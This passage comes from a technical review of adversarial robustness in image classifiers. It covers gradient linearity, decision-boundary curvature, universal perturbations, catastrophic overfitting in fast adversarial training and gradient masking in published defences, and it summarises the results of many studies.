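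Another experiment by Sotoudeh and Thakur suggests that individual regions matter little. Integrated gradients, a method for attributing a prediction to individual pixels, uses the average gradient on the line from a black image to the photograph. In three CIFAR-10 networks, this line crossed about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 regions on average. Averaging the gradients at about 92 evenly spaced points was enough to come within 5% of the exact result in the two smaller networks, and 223 points were enough in the largest, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The average gradient therefore can't have depended on the details of most regions. The gradient itself need not have been constant, since these lines are much longer than an attack and averaging cancels some of the variation.

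Sotoudeh and Thakur refuted the idea that attacks stay within one linear region, and they gave good evidence that the gradient is not nearly constant in the networks they tested, but they did not refute the claim that many tiny changes add up along a direction that can be found from the gradient at the image.

### Forecasting the distance to the boundary

A forecast's direction can be much more or much less accurate than its size. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) showed this in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, using a 12-layer network that distinguished ships from planes. They used numerical optimisation to find the closest point on the decision boundary to each image, then compared it with two forecasts from the gradient at the image.

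The usual formula estimates an image's distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the two outputs by the slope. It underestimated the distance by a factor of about two for images very close to the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some others. But when Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed the gradient's direction until they reached the boundary, the distance was on average only 1.06 times the shortest distance. For 7% of the images, this path left the range of valid pixel values before it reached the boundary.

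In this network, the gradient gave a useful direction but a bad estimate of how fast the output would change, because the slope at an image was often many times the average slope on the way to the boundary. The network was unusual in ways that may affect this result. It had smooth activations instead of ReLUs, its inputs were 200 numbers summarising each image instead of the pixels, and its test accuracy was only 84%.

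### An attack that relies on linear forecasts

Melamed and colleagues' attack, MALT, puts a linear forecast to practical use. With many classes, an attacker has to choose which wrong class to aim for, and the class with the second-highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. If every logit is linear, the distance to the boundary with class j is

(logit of the current class − logit of class j) / ‖difference between their gradients‖

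For example, suppose class A's logit is 2 below the current class's and the gap closes by 1 per unit of distance, while class B's logit is 6 below and the gap closes by 6 per unit. Class A has the higher logit, but its boundary is 2 units away and class B's is only 1.

MALT calculates this distance for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then attacks the nearest nine with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Melamed and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack, the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard of robust models. AutoAttack runs four attacks, two of which target the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.

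The tests covered four CIFAR-100 models with a budget of 8/255 and five ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255, all from the top of RobustBench. MALT fooled each model on every image that AutoAttack did, and usually on a few more. This raised the success rate by at most 0.07 percentage points, or seven images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100. The larger benefit was speed, as MALT ran about 3.5 times faster than AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and five times faster on ImageNet. In the worst case, it needs about 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack.

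In two of the ImageNet examples, MALT succeeded by targeting classes that ranked only 18th and 52nd by logit. Raising the number of candidates from 100 to all 1,000 classes did not fool the Swin-L model on any more images, so 100 candidates were enough.

MALT's success shows that the gradients at the image rank the boundaries well. It doesn't show that the predicted distances are accurate, because the ranking would be the same if every distance were too small by a factor of three. It also doesn't show that the gradient stays constant, because APGD recomputes it at each of 100 steps.

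Melamed and colleagues also tested linearity directly, on a Swin-L model for ImageNet and a WideResNet for CIFAR-100. They divided a path within the budget into 100 steps and measured the change in the gradient as a fraction of its starting length. In random directions, the total change was very small. Along the gradient, the change per step was small, but the total was noticeably larger. Small changes per step are weak evidence of linearity, because 100 changes of 1% each could add up to a total change of 100%.

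The total change was about the same on both datasets, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many input dimensions. Melamed and colleagues took this as support for near-linearity at the mesoscopic scale. But their formal definition requires the change to shrink towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, and similar values from two different networks don't show that.

Melamed and colleagues' plots of the logits are more convincing. Along adversarial paths for several images, the logits stayed close to straight-line predictions made from the starting point. They looked less straight for one image on which AutoAttack had failed to fool the network. The researchers suspect this is because adversarial examples for that image are hard to find.

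### Can the two studies both be right?

They can, mostly because they looked at different networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur's case against linearity rests mainly on ordinary networks, while Melamed and colleagues used only models trained to be robust. Robust training makes a network much straighter, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, showed by attacking a CIFAR-10 network before and after they fine-tuned it on adversarial examples. The budget was 4/255, and the figures are the shares of images that the network still classified correctly:

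| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned on adversarial examples | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Recomputing the gradient made the attack far more effective against the ordinary network. The same kind of network classified 94.9% of unaltered images correctly, so FGSM's single step accounts for about 60% of the accuracy lost under PGD. In the fine-tuned network, 20 steps of PGD lowered accuracy by only four points more than FGSM did. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pointed out that networks like the fine-tuned one are in one sense easier to fool, because a simple attack does almost as well as a complex one.

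The studies also judged linearity by different standards. Logits can stay fairly straight along a path even when the gradient changes by 250%, if most of that change is at right angles to the path. Nobody has shown that this happened in Sotoudeh and Thakur's networks, so it is unclear how well a linear approximation would have predicted their outputs.

More recent evidence also suggests considerable non-linearity in networks without robust training. The image encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested departed from the linear prediction at a small fraction of the usual perturbation budget. But the perturbations were random, and the linear part of the response is small in random directions because most of the contributions to it cancel. Modest curvature therefore produces a large percentage error.

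### What curvature does to the distance

Curvature describes the simplest departure from a straight line. For a small perturbation r, the second-order expansion of a smooth function is

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + g · r + ½ rᵀHr

where g is the gradient at x. H is the Hessian, a square matrix that records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each input number changes. The middle term is the straight-line forecast, and the last term bends it.

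Take an image with a margin of 1, and suppose that the margin falls at a rate of 2 per unit of distance in the direction of an attack. With no curvature, the boundary is 0.5 away. If the function has a curvature of 4 towards the boundary, the margin after a distance t is

1 − 2t − 2t²

which reaches zero at t = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37. With the same curvature in the other direction, the margin is 1 − 2t + 2t². This never falls below 0.5, so an attack along this line would fail, although the gradient at the image is the same.

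Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a general version of this calculation. Let c be the rise in the loss that is enough to change the prediction, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which is its curvature in the most sharply rising direction. If the second-order expansion is accurate, the smallest adversarial perturbation has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

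Replacing ‖g‖ in the same formula with the component of g in the most curved direction gives an upper limit. The two limits coincide if the gradient points exactly in that direction. The average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, while two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With c = 1, ‖g‖ = 2 and ν = 4, the lower limit is again 0.37, and a cosine of 0.43 gives an upper limit of 0.52.

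The Hessian of a ReLU network's logits is zero inside every linear region, so measuring it at a single point is uninformative. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compared gradients a finite distance apart, which averages over many regions. At 100 test images, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced them.

This method measures the curvature of the loss, not of the margin. In a two-class linear classifier with weights w, the margin is straight, but the logistic loss has a curvature of p(1 − p)‖w‖² along w, where p is the probability of the correct class. Some of the measured curvature therefore comes from the loss function rather than from bends in the network. This part always points along the gradient, which may help explain why the cosine rose to 0.90 as the network became straighter.

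### Mostly flat boundaries with a few curved directions

The shape of the decision boundary doesn't depend on the choice of loss. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured it in two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN. For each of 1,000 images, they found the closest boundary point z and calculated how much the boundary bends there in a direction v that lies along its surface:

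κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖)

Here F is the difference between the logits of the two classes that meet at the boundary, and H is the Hessian of F. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and clearly curved in a few. In those few, it bent more towards the original image than away from it.

The boundary curved in largely the same directions for different images. Fawzi and colleagues calculated these directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary was also strongly curved along them near other images. The part of an adversarial perturbation that lay in the 200 most important shared directions had 64% of the perturbation's full length for LeNet and 60% for NiN, compared with 25% for random noise. Squared lengths add across perpendicular directions, so these 200 of the 3,072 dimensions accounted for about 40% of the squared length, and the remaining dimensions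 accounted for the rest.

Noise within these 200 dimensions changed LeNet's predictions far more often than noise outside them. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) similarly reports that moving an image along strongly curved directions changed the score of the associated class, while moving it along flat directions barely affected any score over a wide range of distances.

Curved and vulnerable directions will tend to coincide even if neither property causes the other, because a network's output is both flat and safe along any direction it ignores completely. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that a curved boundary isn't necessarily easier to attack than a flat one, because the difficulty depends on its distance from the image.

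Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether inputs that an ImageNet network gives the same label form a connected region. They took two such inputs and checked the straight line between them. If the midpoint had a different label, they moved it the shortest distance back into the class and repeated this on both halves. They found a path within the class for all 1,000 pairs of natural images, and for all 1,000 pairs in each of two harder settings, in which one end was an adversarial image or a slightly altered random image. They checked only sampled points, so they could have missed narrow gaps. A random point on the straight line between two natural images of the same class had that class's label about 80% of the time.

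### One perturbation for many images

If the boundary faces similar directions near different images, a single perturbation should be able to fool a network on many of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues had already found such perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). Their algorithm goes through a set of images, and whenever the current perturbation fails on one, it adds the smallest further change that takes that image across the boundary. If the total then exceeds the size limit, the algorithm shrinks it back to the limit.

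With 10,000 training images and a budget of 10/255, the resulting perturbations changed the predictions of six ImageNet networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of images not used to compute them. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 images changed the predictions on more than 30% of new images, although the 500 included no examples from half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

To find out why this works, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images. Each of these is perpendicular to the boundary where it meets it, so together they show which way the boundary faces. They were concentrated in a small number of dimensions. On CaffeNet, with all perturbations scaled to the same Euclidean length, about 4% of the length of a typical image, the results were:

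| Perturbation | Share of images with a changed label |
|---|---|
| Random direction in the whole input space | 10% |
| Random direction among the 100 main boundary-facing directions | 38% |
| Universal perturbation | about 85% |

If the decision boundary were oriented in unrelated directions near different images, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise that fools the network. Such noise is at least ten times longer than the universal perturbation actually found.

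Universal perturbations are hard to reconcile with an extreme fine-scale explanation, in which each adversarial example exploits irregularities found only in one small part of input space. The linear explanation for a single image doesn't imply them either, because a network could be almost linear near every image with a different gradient at each one. In these networks, many of the vulnerable directions are shared across the whole dataset. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, most of the squared length of universal perturbations lies in the shared curved directions.

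### The size of the whole boundary

A boundary with many folds has a larger surface area than a flat one. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) proposed measuring this area in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*. The points within a small distance r of the boundary form a layer of thickness 2r, whose volume is roughly 2r times the surface area. They estimate this volume by sampling random points and counting how many change label under an FGSM attack with a very small budget.

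They applied the method to networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Among convolutional networks, those with a smaller boundary were more accurate. In fully connected networks, the relationship varied by task.

This is evidence that smoother boundaries go with better generalisation, but accuracy on unaltered images is not the same as robustness. A small, smooth boundary can still run very close to the data, as in the tilted linear classifiers of Tanay and Griffin. The method also relies on FGSM to find the boundary. Burfitt and colleagues report that in networks trained for a very long time, the gradient was often close to zero away from the boundary, and FGSM became much less effective.

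### Why robust networks can be more linear

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks that are too linear, but adversarial training makes networks more linear as well as more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether the straightening causes the robustness or merely accompanies it. They fine-tuned ordinary networks without any adversarial examples, using a method they called CURE, which adds the penalty

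‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

to the loss ℓ. Here z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, and h sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD, they obtained these accuracies:

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under attack | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
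| WideResNet, unaltered images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, under attack | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

A penalty on changes in the gradient therefore provided most of the robustness that adversarial training did. PGD's failure to find adversarial examples doesn't fully explain the gain, since the WideResNet still had an accuracy of 41.1% against PGD with 100 steps and 44.5% against an attack that doesn't use gradients.

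The apparent contradiction disappears once we separate how straight a function is from how steep it is. The boundary's distance depends on both, as we can see by varying the earlier example with a margin of 1:

| Slope towards the boundary | Curvature towards the boundary | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.59 |

The steep straight function is more vulnerable than the gentle curved one, so straightness alone offers no protection. In Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, a linear function is easy to fool because its weights have a large total, which makes it steep. The gentle straight function is the most robust of the four, and also the one where a single gradient best predicts what an attack can achieve.

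Steepness only matters relative to the margin. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes a network ten times as steep, but it also multiplies every margin by ten, and the boundary does not move.

The table also suggests why reducing the slope at the training images is not enough. Cutting the slope from 2 to 0.5 quadruples the distance to the boundary when there is no curvature, but with a curvature of 4 the distance grows only from 0.37 to 0.59. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that earlier methods for penalising the gradient's size either had not produced significant robustness on complex datasets or had not been tested thoroughly. A small gradient at the image can also make an attack fail without moving the boundary.

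CURE probably affects both the curvature and the slope of the loss. For a linear classifier, the curvature of the logistic loss is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, so penalizing this curvature can also reduce the slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tracked curvature and accuracy during training but not the length of the gradient, so their results don't show how much of the robustness came from each.

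Later work has looked for other ways to keep curvature low. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robustness on new images from getting worse as adversarial training continues, which is a common problem. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) limits steepness and curvature together. If no layer increases the distance between two points, the curvature of the whole network is at most the sum of the curvatures of its layers. Such a limit holds everywhere in input space, so it can provide a guarantee instead of a forecast. In the example with a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2, if the curvature is nowhere above 4, no perturbation shorter than about 0.37 can change the prediction.

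## How do small irregularities change the path of an attack?

In the earlier example of a line with ripples, the slope varied a lot but never became negative. Faster ripples can make it point the wrong way. Take a loss that depends on a single number t:

L(t) = 2t + 0.01 · sin(1000t)

It never differs from the straight line 2t by more than 0.01. But its slope is

2 + 10 · cos(1000t)

which swings between −8 and 12 and is negative at about 44% of points. An attacker who wants to raise the loss should increase t, yet at nearly half of all starting points the gradient points the other way. The ripples repeat about every 0.006, and the average slope over one full ripple is exactly 2.

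Suppose an attack starts near t = 0, and the network gives a wrong answer once the loss exceeds 0.1. Without the ripples, the decision boundary would be at t = 0.05. With them, the loss crosses 0.1 only between t = 0.045 and t = 0.055. The ripples hardly change where the errors are, but they can determine whether an attack finds them.

### Steps, random starts and bends

A one-step attack with a budget of 0.1 jumps over all the ripples. It succeeds whenever the slope at its starting point has the right sign, which is 56% of the time. An iterated attack with steps much shorter than a ripple does worse because it climbs to the nearest crest, less than 0.004 away, and then steps back and forth across it. Reaching the crest raises the loss by at most 0.027.

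Random starting points help the one-step attack because each one falls on a different part of a ripple. With five starting points, the chance that the slope has the wrong sign at all of them is under 2%.

An image has thousands of numbers instead of one, so the outcome depends less on chance. If each number had its own ripple of this kind, FGSM would move about 56% of them the right way and the rest the wrong way. This would raise the loss about 13% as much as a perfect attack could, which might still be enough to fool the network.

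Ripples can also bend the path of an iterated attack. We can treat the gradient at each step as an overall slope plus a local part that depends on the exact position. If the local parts at ten successive steps are unrelated, they add up to only about three times the size of one local part, while the overall slope adds up to ten times its size. The path zigzags, but its net direction is closer to the overall slope than a single gradient is.

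A path can also bend because the overall slope turns. Averaging the gradient over many points near the image helps to distinguish this from the effect of ripples. If a one-step attack works much better with the averaged gradient, ripples were probably the cause; otherwise, a larger bend is more likely. Some bends don't hurt a one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the loss becomes locally convex (curves upwards) during training, and a convex loss is highest at the edge of the budget.

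### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that depth alone can make gradients irregular. They built random ReLU networks with a single input, a single output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

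Their explanation counts paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every neuron on it is active. For a typical pair of inputs, half the neurons in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Of the paths that are active for the first input, the share that are also active for the second therefore halves with every layer. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is

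1 / 2ᴸ

which is about 0.001 for ten layers. Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and there the correlation can fall much more slowly. With batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, it falls roughly as 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 for a 100-layer residual network if each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth, and 0.1 if it isn't.

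These results apply to networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The formula also describes pairs of inputs that share only half of their active neurons. An image and its adversarial example are usually much closer together than such a pair, so the formula doesn't contradict the proofs that some random networks are nearly linear over the distance of an attack.

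The term "shattered gradients" has a second meaning in work on defences. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) uses a classification by Athalye and colleagues, which defines shattered gradients as missing or incorrect gradients caused by operations without a usable derivative or by numerical errors. The classification also includes stochastic gradients, which depend on randomness inside the model, and gradients that are too small or too large to use.

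### Networks that learn to weaken the attack

Irregularities can also arise because they lower the training loss. One-step adversarial training minimises the loss on examples from a one-step attack. This loss can fall because the network becomes robust, or because its gradient changes so that the attack produces harmless examples.

The sharp bend around an image that Tramèr and colleagues described in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* weakens the attack in this way. They measured the effect on two ImageNet networks. The one-step attack was a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely, with a budget of 16/256. The table gives the share of images each network got wrong:

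| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, one-step training | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, one-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |
| One step, made on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |

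The trained Inception v3 was almost as accurate under the one-step attack as on unaltered images. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised its error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Examples made on a different network, Inception v4, also fooled it more often than examples made on Inception v3 itself. On this network, a random first step worked even better than a first step along the gradient at the image.

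The trained Inception v3 still had a gradient, with an average length of 0.17 versus 0.10 in the ordinary one. The gradient's direction changed, and the average cosine between the perturbations of a one-step and an iterated attack fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Examples made on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They fooled Inception v4 on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3.

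Researchers call this gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines it as occurring when a model's local gradient direction doesn't usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues reduced the masking by adding adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network in training cannot weaken those examples by changing its own gradient. For Inception v3, the one-step attack then produced up to 18% of the loss that an iterated attack produced, compared with 7% before and 19% for an ordinary network. The new networks resisted transferred attacks better, but iterated attacks made directly on them still worked about as well as before.

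### Catastrophic overfitting

This failure can happen suddenly. A network in one-step adversarial training may become fairly robust to iterated attacks and then lose that robustness within one epoch (a single pass through the training data). Wong, Rice and Kolter named this "catastrophic overfitting" in 2020.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, linked the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They measured the cosine between a network's gradient at an image and its gradient at a random point within the budget. They call this "gradient alignment", but studies of transfer use that term for comparing two networks at the same input, so we will call their measure the local cosine.

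A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The local cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so gradients within the budget went from nearly parallel to nearly perpendicular.

The collapse happened even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the cause. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others. On an unaltered image, most of the ReLUs after this filter were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient almost completely. Setting this filter to zero raised the local cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse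 in deep networks.

### Why random starts help in training

Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point within the budget could prevent the collapse, and suggested that it worked by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but setting every pixel change to +ε or −ε, which removed the variety that random starts added. The network's robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

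Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. Some of the gradient step undoes the random change, and some of it falls outside the budget and gets cut off. With a random start, a step of size α and d input numbers, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most

√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With a random start and the recommended step of 1.25ε, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 0.89 · ε√d, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM. At a budget of 8/255, this is roughly equivalent to FGSM with a step of 7/255. A linear approximation is usually more accurate over a shorter distance.

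The experimental results supported this. With training stopped before any collapse, robust accuracy was 36.4% for plain FGSM, 45.4% for FGSM with the shorter step and no randomness, and 45.6% for FGSM with a random start. Random starts also raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero.

In training, a random start seems to help mainly by shortening the perturbation, rather than by escaping a sharp bend as it does in an attack.

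### Keeping the gradient steady

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y) )

where η is a random change within the budget. Unlike the CURE penalty, it depends only on the gradient's direction and not on its length. GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. It made FGSM training about three times slower.

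*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods under the same conditions. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack and training time for four of them, averaged over three runs. LIET is a one-step method that removes label information during training. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet time |
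|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 min | 14.9% | 135 min |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 min | 17.9% | 599 min |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 min | 19.9% | 191 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 min | 19.8% | 476 min |

The FGSM figures are well above zero because Pan and Yao kept the most robust version of each network from its training run. GradAlign still works, but on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer than PGD training and produced a less robust network. LIET nearly matched PGD training in robustness on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeded it on Tiny-ImageNet, so good robustness doesn't require an explicit penalty on changes in the gradient.

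Another method, ELLE, does encourage local linearity directly, but it was unstable on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy averaged 47% under 50-step PGD and 32% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation across runs was 25 points. At least one of the three runs had probably collapsed, and the collapse mostly did not show up under PGD.

### What a collapsed network looks like

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and moved images along the FGSM direction by different amounts. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and high again at 6/255. When they moved images the opposite way, which should lower the loss, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network handles the perturbation size it was trained on but fails at some smaller ones.

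The fine-scale explanation predicts this alternation of right and wrong answers along a line, although here it appears in a network that one-step training has distorted. It differs from the ripple example in two ways. The accuracy curve was smooth at small step sizes, so the irregularity consists of a few large swings, each a sizeable part of the budget. The swings are also large enough to cross the decision boundary. Errors do move closer to the images during the collapse, but FGSM misses them because its step is too large.

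SORA, a training method from Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the size of the attack step, shortening it when the loss becomes too curved. It measures curvature by comparing two gradients that one-step training already computes, one at the start of the attack step and one at the end. In one run, the cosine between these gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

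On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier one-step methods reached 1.9%. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always chose the largest step available, which suggests the loss stayed nearly linear throughout training.

### Why training doesn't correct the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse much more closely, saving a copy of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two successive copies, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

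Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the network with these averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD throughout. Pan then measured the network along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along this line, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, so one-step training puts almost no pressure on the weights to reverse the change. Although the loss is nearly flat along this line in weight space, the same change in weights makes it far more irregular in input space.

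Images with small margins became vulnerable first. About 16% of the initially robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did, and the order was partly the same in a separately trained network.

Pan reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness dropped. This prevented a lasting collapse in every run that used a training method designed for this purpose, and that method reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The reset did not work with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

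Other recent studies describe the collapse in terms of what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. This would fit the jump in FGSM accuracy, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the perturbation can therefore carry information about that label. Both accounts are compatible with a loss of local linearity, since they concern what the network has learned and not the shape of the resulting function.

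A steadier gradient doesn't help against every kind of attack. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attacks that change only a few pixels, by any amount. Training with a one-step version gave a robust accuracy of 0.0%, compared with 36.2% for 20 steps. The one-step attack chose the wrong pixels, and applying only part of its perturbation never brought accuracy below 69%, although a stronger attack fooled the same network on every image. GradAlign didn't solve this problem. Softened labels and a modified loss, which make the training loss change more smoothly with the weights, worked better.

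### Defences with a rugged loss surface

Several published defences owed part of their apparent robustness to irregularities. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) examined six such defences in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*. Four add random noise inside the network. The other two are deterministic. k-WTA replaces the ReLU with a discontinuous function, and Anti-Adversaries (AA) adds a layer in front of the network that makes the loss discontinuous.

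Their attack replaces the loss with its average over Gaussian noise,

L̃(x) = average of L(x + η, y) over η

and estimates the gradient of L̃ by averaging the gradients at several random points around the current image. In the ripple example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 would reduce the ripple's largest contribution to the slope from 10 to about 0.1 and leave the overall slope of 2 unchanged. The noise has to be wide enough to cover the ripples but narrow enough to preserve the larger shape of the loss.

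The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, with and without smoothing:

| Defence | Random? | PGD | PGD with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | Yes | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| L2P | Yes | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | Yes | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | Yes | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| AA | No | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-WTA | No | 48.2% | 30.7% |

Smoothing made the attack stronger against every defence, although the difference was small for L2P and SE-SNN. The results for AA and k-WTA are the clearest evidence that a rugged loss had kept the ordinary attack from finding errors, because these defences have no internal randomness for the averaging to remove. Each smoothed step takes more computation because it needs a gradient at every sampled point, but for k-WTA, ten smoothed steps lowered accuracy to 33.1%, compared with 48.2% after 100 ordinary steps.

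A more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combines predictions from several layers of a network and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Zhang and colleagues plotted its loss near an image and found large spikes. Most of the spikes disappeared when they fixed the random noise. Averaging the loss over the noise showed a smoother overall shape, though small spikes remained.

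The defence had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues first lowered this to 54.0% with 500 steps of PGD. They then made the adversarial examples on a version of the model that combined its layers with a simple average, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the noise lowered it to 27.5%, and further changes, including more steps and a different loss, lowered it to 11.3%. AutoAttack had missed these additional errors even though they were within the perturbation budget.

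Gradient masking can occur without visible ruggedness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found ballot classifiers so confident that limited numerical precision rounded their gradients to exactly zero. A modified loss solved this. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a fully differentiable model with about 91% accuracy under attack, although its true robust accuracy was below 20%.

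### What a failed attack says about distance

An adversarial example at distance r proves that the decision boundary is at most r away, but an attack that fails to find one within r doesn't prove that the boundary is farther away. In the ripple example, an iterated attack gets stuck within 0.004 of its starting point, even though the boundary is about 0.05 away, well within the budget of 0.1.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) distinguishes a robust model, which has a more distant boundary, from a masked model, whose gradient points in a different direction. The two models can have the same accuracy under a particular attack.

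It suggests masking if one-step attacks beat iterated attacks, if attacks that don't use gradients beat those that do, or if examples transferred from another model work better than examples made on the model itself. Testing with a weak iterated attack is not enough to rule masking out. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy under three small steps of PGD rose to 86%, while ten steps broke the network.

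Researchers can also test whether an attack finds adversarial examples that are known to exist. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of the defended model so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack originally used to evaluate the defence. The attack found an example only 60% of the time, so its failures on the original model were weak evidence of robustness.

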